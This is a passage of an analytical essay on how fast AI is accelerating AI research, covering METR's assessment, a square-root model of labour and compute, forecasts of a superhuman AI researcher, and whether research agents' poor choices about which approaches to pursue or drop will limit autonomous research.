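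The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Doubling the overall pace probably requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

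1. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. A simple model makes progress proportional to √(L × C), where L is labour and C is experiment compute. With C unchanged, progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.
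3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To maintain the new pace for several months, the increase in labour may have to be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. The staff's figure could be too high, because people tend to overrate their tools.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much poor allocation would slow progress. Suppose agents waste half of all experiment compute on refining approaches they should have dropped. Effective C is halved, so progress slows by 29%, and doubling the labour would make up for it. If labour has already increased tenfold, the company is still far ahead. On this model, poor allocation slows the acceleration but doesn't come close to stopping it.

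That conclusion depends on how well labour can replace experiments. In the square-root model, enough labour can always compensate for wasted compute. If agents can answer some questions only by running large experiments, adding more agents will eventually stop helping, and choosing the right experiments will matter more as labour gets cheaper.

### Forecasts of a fully automated researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work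 will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their estimates come from several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, matched to AI speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
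| Extrapolating how much each gain in general capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use data from the same company and the same few months, so they don't independently confirm one another. The full model's date also moves later when the group adds its estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

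None of the methods simply extends METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that horizons have huge weaknesses as a basis for their model. Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The 12-month delay therefore can't just be added to the dates in the table.

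Research taste, or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, is the part of the forecast closest to effort allocation. In the full model's typical scenario, AI already had the taste of a median researcher at the company in September 2026. The group inferred this from the overall pace of progress and did not test it directly. If people still supply most of the taste and AI mainly speeds up the rest of the work, AI's taste could be much weaker at the same pace of progress. A fully automated researcher would then arrive later than the model predicts.

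OpenAI's own goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is less demanding because the system would work under human supervision. OpenAI could reach it while people still decide which projects to start and drop, whereas a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures sense would have to make those decisions itself. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

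### The case for a lasting bottleneck

The way models learn gives some support to the view that poor allocation will hold back autonomous research. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result quickly. One machine can run a five-minute experiment 288 times a day but can complete a month-long project only 12 times a year. Training on short experiments may make an agent better at each step without teaching it which month-long project to begin. The weak results on METR's judgment tasks fit this account, as does the finding that training on bandit problems often made models greedier.

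Greater general ability hasn't reliably removed the problem either. More reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse at the searches with traps, and in one shadow evaluation a different model explored for too long instead of too briefly. OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment in interviews and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

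Poor allocation may also do more harm as the number of agents grows. A person who chooses a bad project wastes a few months of one career, but a thousand copies of a model with the same preferences can all choose that project. The crowding in the Averroes Labs experiment is direct evidence that this happens.

The weak point in this argument is the word "lasting", because most of the evidence is from one date and can't show whether allocation is improving more slowly than other abilities. OpenAI's figures for real work rose a lot in seven months, and METR, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

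### Ways around it

The opposing argument is that companies don't need agents with good judgment if they can compensate for bad judgment cheaply.

Scaffolds have the best experimental support. Fork-and-flush, cleared histories and organized records all improved results on average. But nearly all the tasks in those experiments had a score that a scaffold could use to pick the best branch. The shadow evaluations had no such score, and a scaffold gains nothing from producing four papers if it has no way to identify the best one.

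Parallel runs are already affordable. OpenAI's median use of agents in October was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI, enough for nearly eight of the $310 classifier runs. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. Extra runs help much less when every copy makes the same mistake, as apparently happened with GPT-5 on a third of METR's two-hour tasks.

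Training could improve allocation directly. A developer could reward a model for its best result after a long run with a randomly chosen budget, so that the model has to learn when to switch. This should be practical for tasks that take hours, but projects that take months would still provide little feedback. Models' judgment may already be improving. OpenAI's researchers said Codex helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas they had credited people with the ideas behind its predecessor. But a few interviews can't establish a trend, and a model that can suggest a good idea may not know how long to pursue it.

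Human direction may be the most important workaround at present. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. A person who checks the log every few hours and notices that an agent is stuck can prevent most of a two-day mistake.

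But people can watch only so many agents. OpenAI's agents ran for about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. If a researcher spent 15 minutes checking each agent after every four hours of its work, the checks would take nearly three hours a day. With ten times as many agents, they would take more than 28 hours. The researcher would have to check less often or let other agents do the checking, and poor allocation would then cause larger losses.

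This suggests that the two arguments apply to different forecasts. Human direction and cheap repeated runs are probably enough for AI to keep speeding up well-defined research over the next year, even if agents remain poor at dividing long budgets. Forecasting research without human direction requires assuming either that agents learn to choose and drop projects or that the quantity of work makes up for bad choices. We have much less evidence for those assumptions than for the acceleration.

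### How much the older studies can tell us

Most of the detailed studies of allocation used models such as GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which are weaker than the best models of December 2026. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, less than a third of a work week. Such evidence can go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about half of that, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

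The few findings about newer models are mixed. GPT-6 Astra adjusted its working time to a stated limit far better than earlier models, which suggests better control over a budget. But when asked to speed up AI software, it used less than half of its eight hours, which suggests that it still stops too early or that it had run out of useful changes. We can't tell from either result whether the agent would leave a depleted approach at the right time.

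METR's finding that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 doesn't show that the newer model allocates effort better either, because a model can reach the same result sooner by writing better code within the same approach. A more informative experiment would give an older and a newer model the same research tasks in the same scaffold, with budgets of 8, 24 and 72 hours and no human help. If the newer model's lead stays the same at every budget, it is more capable but gets no more out of additional time. If its lead grows with the budget, it is using long runs better, and researchers could check the logs to see whether this is because it times switches between approaches better or has fewer failed experiments.
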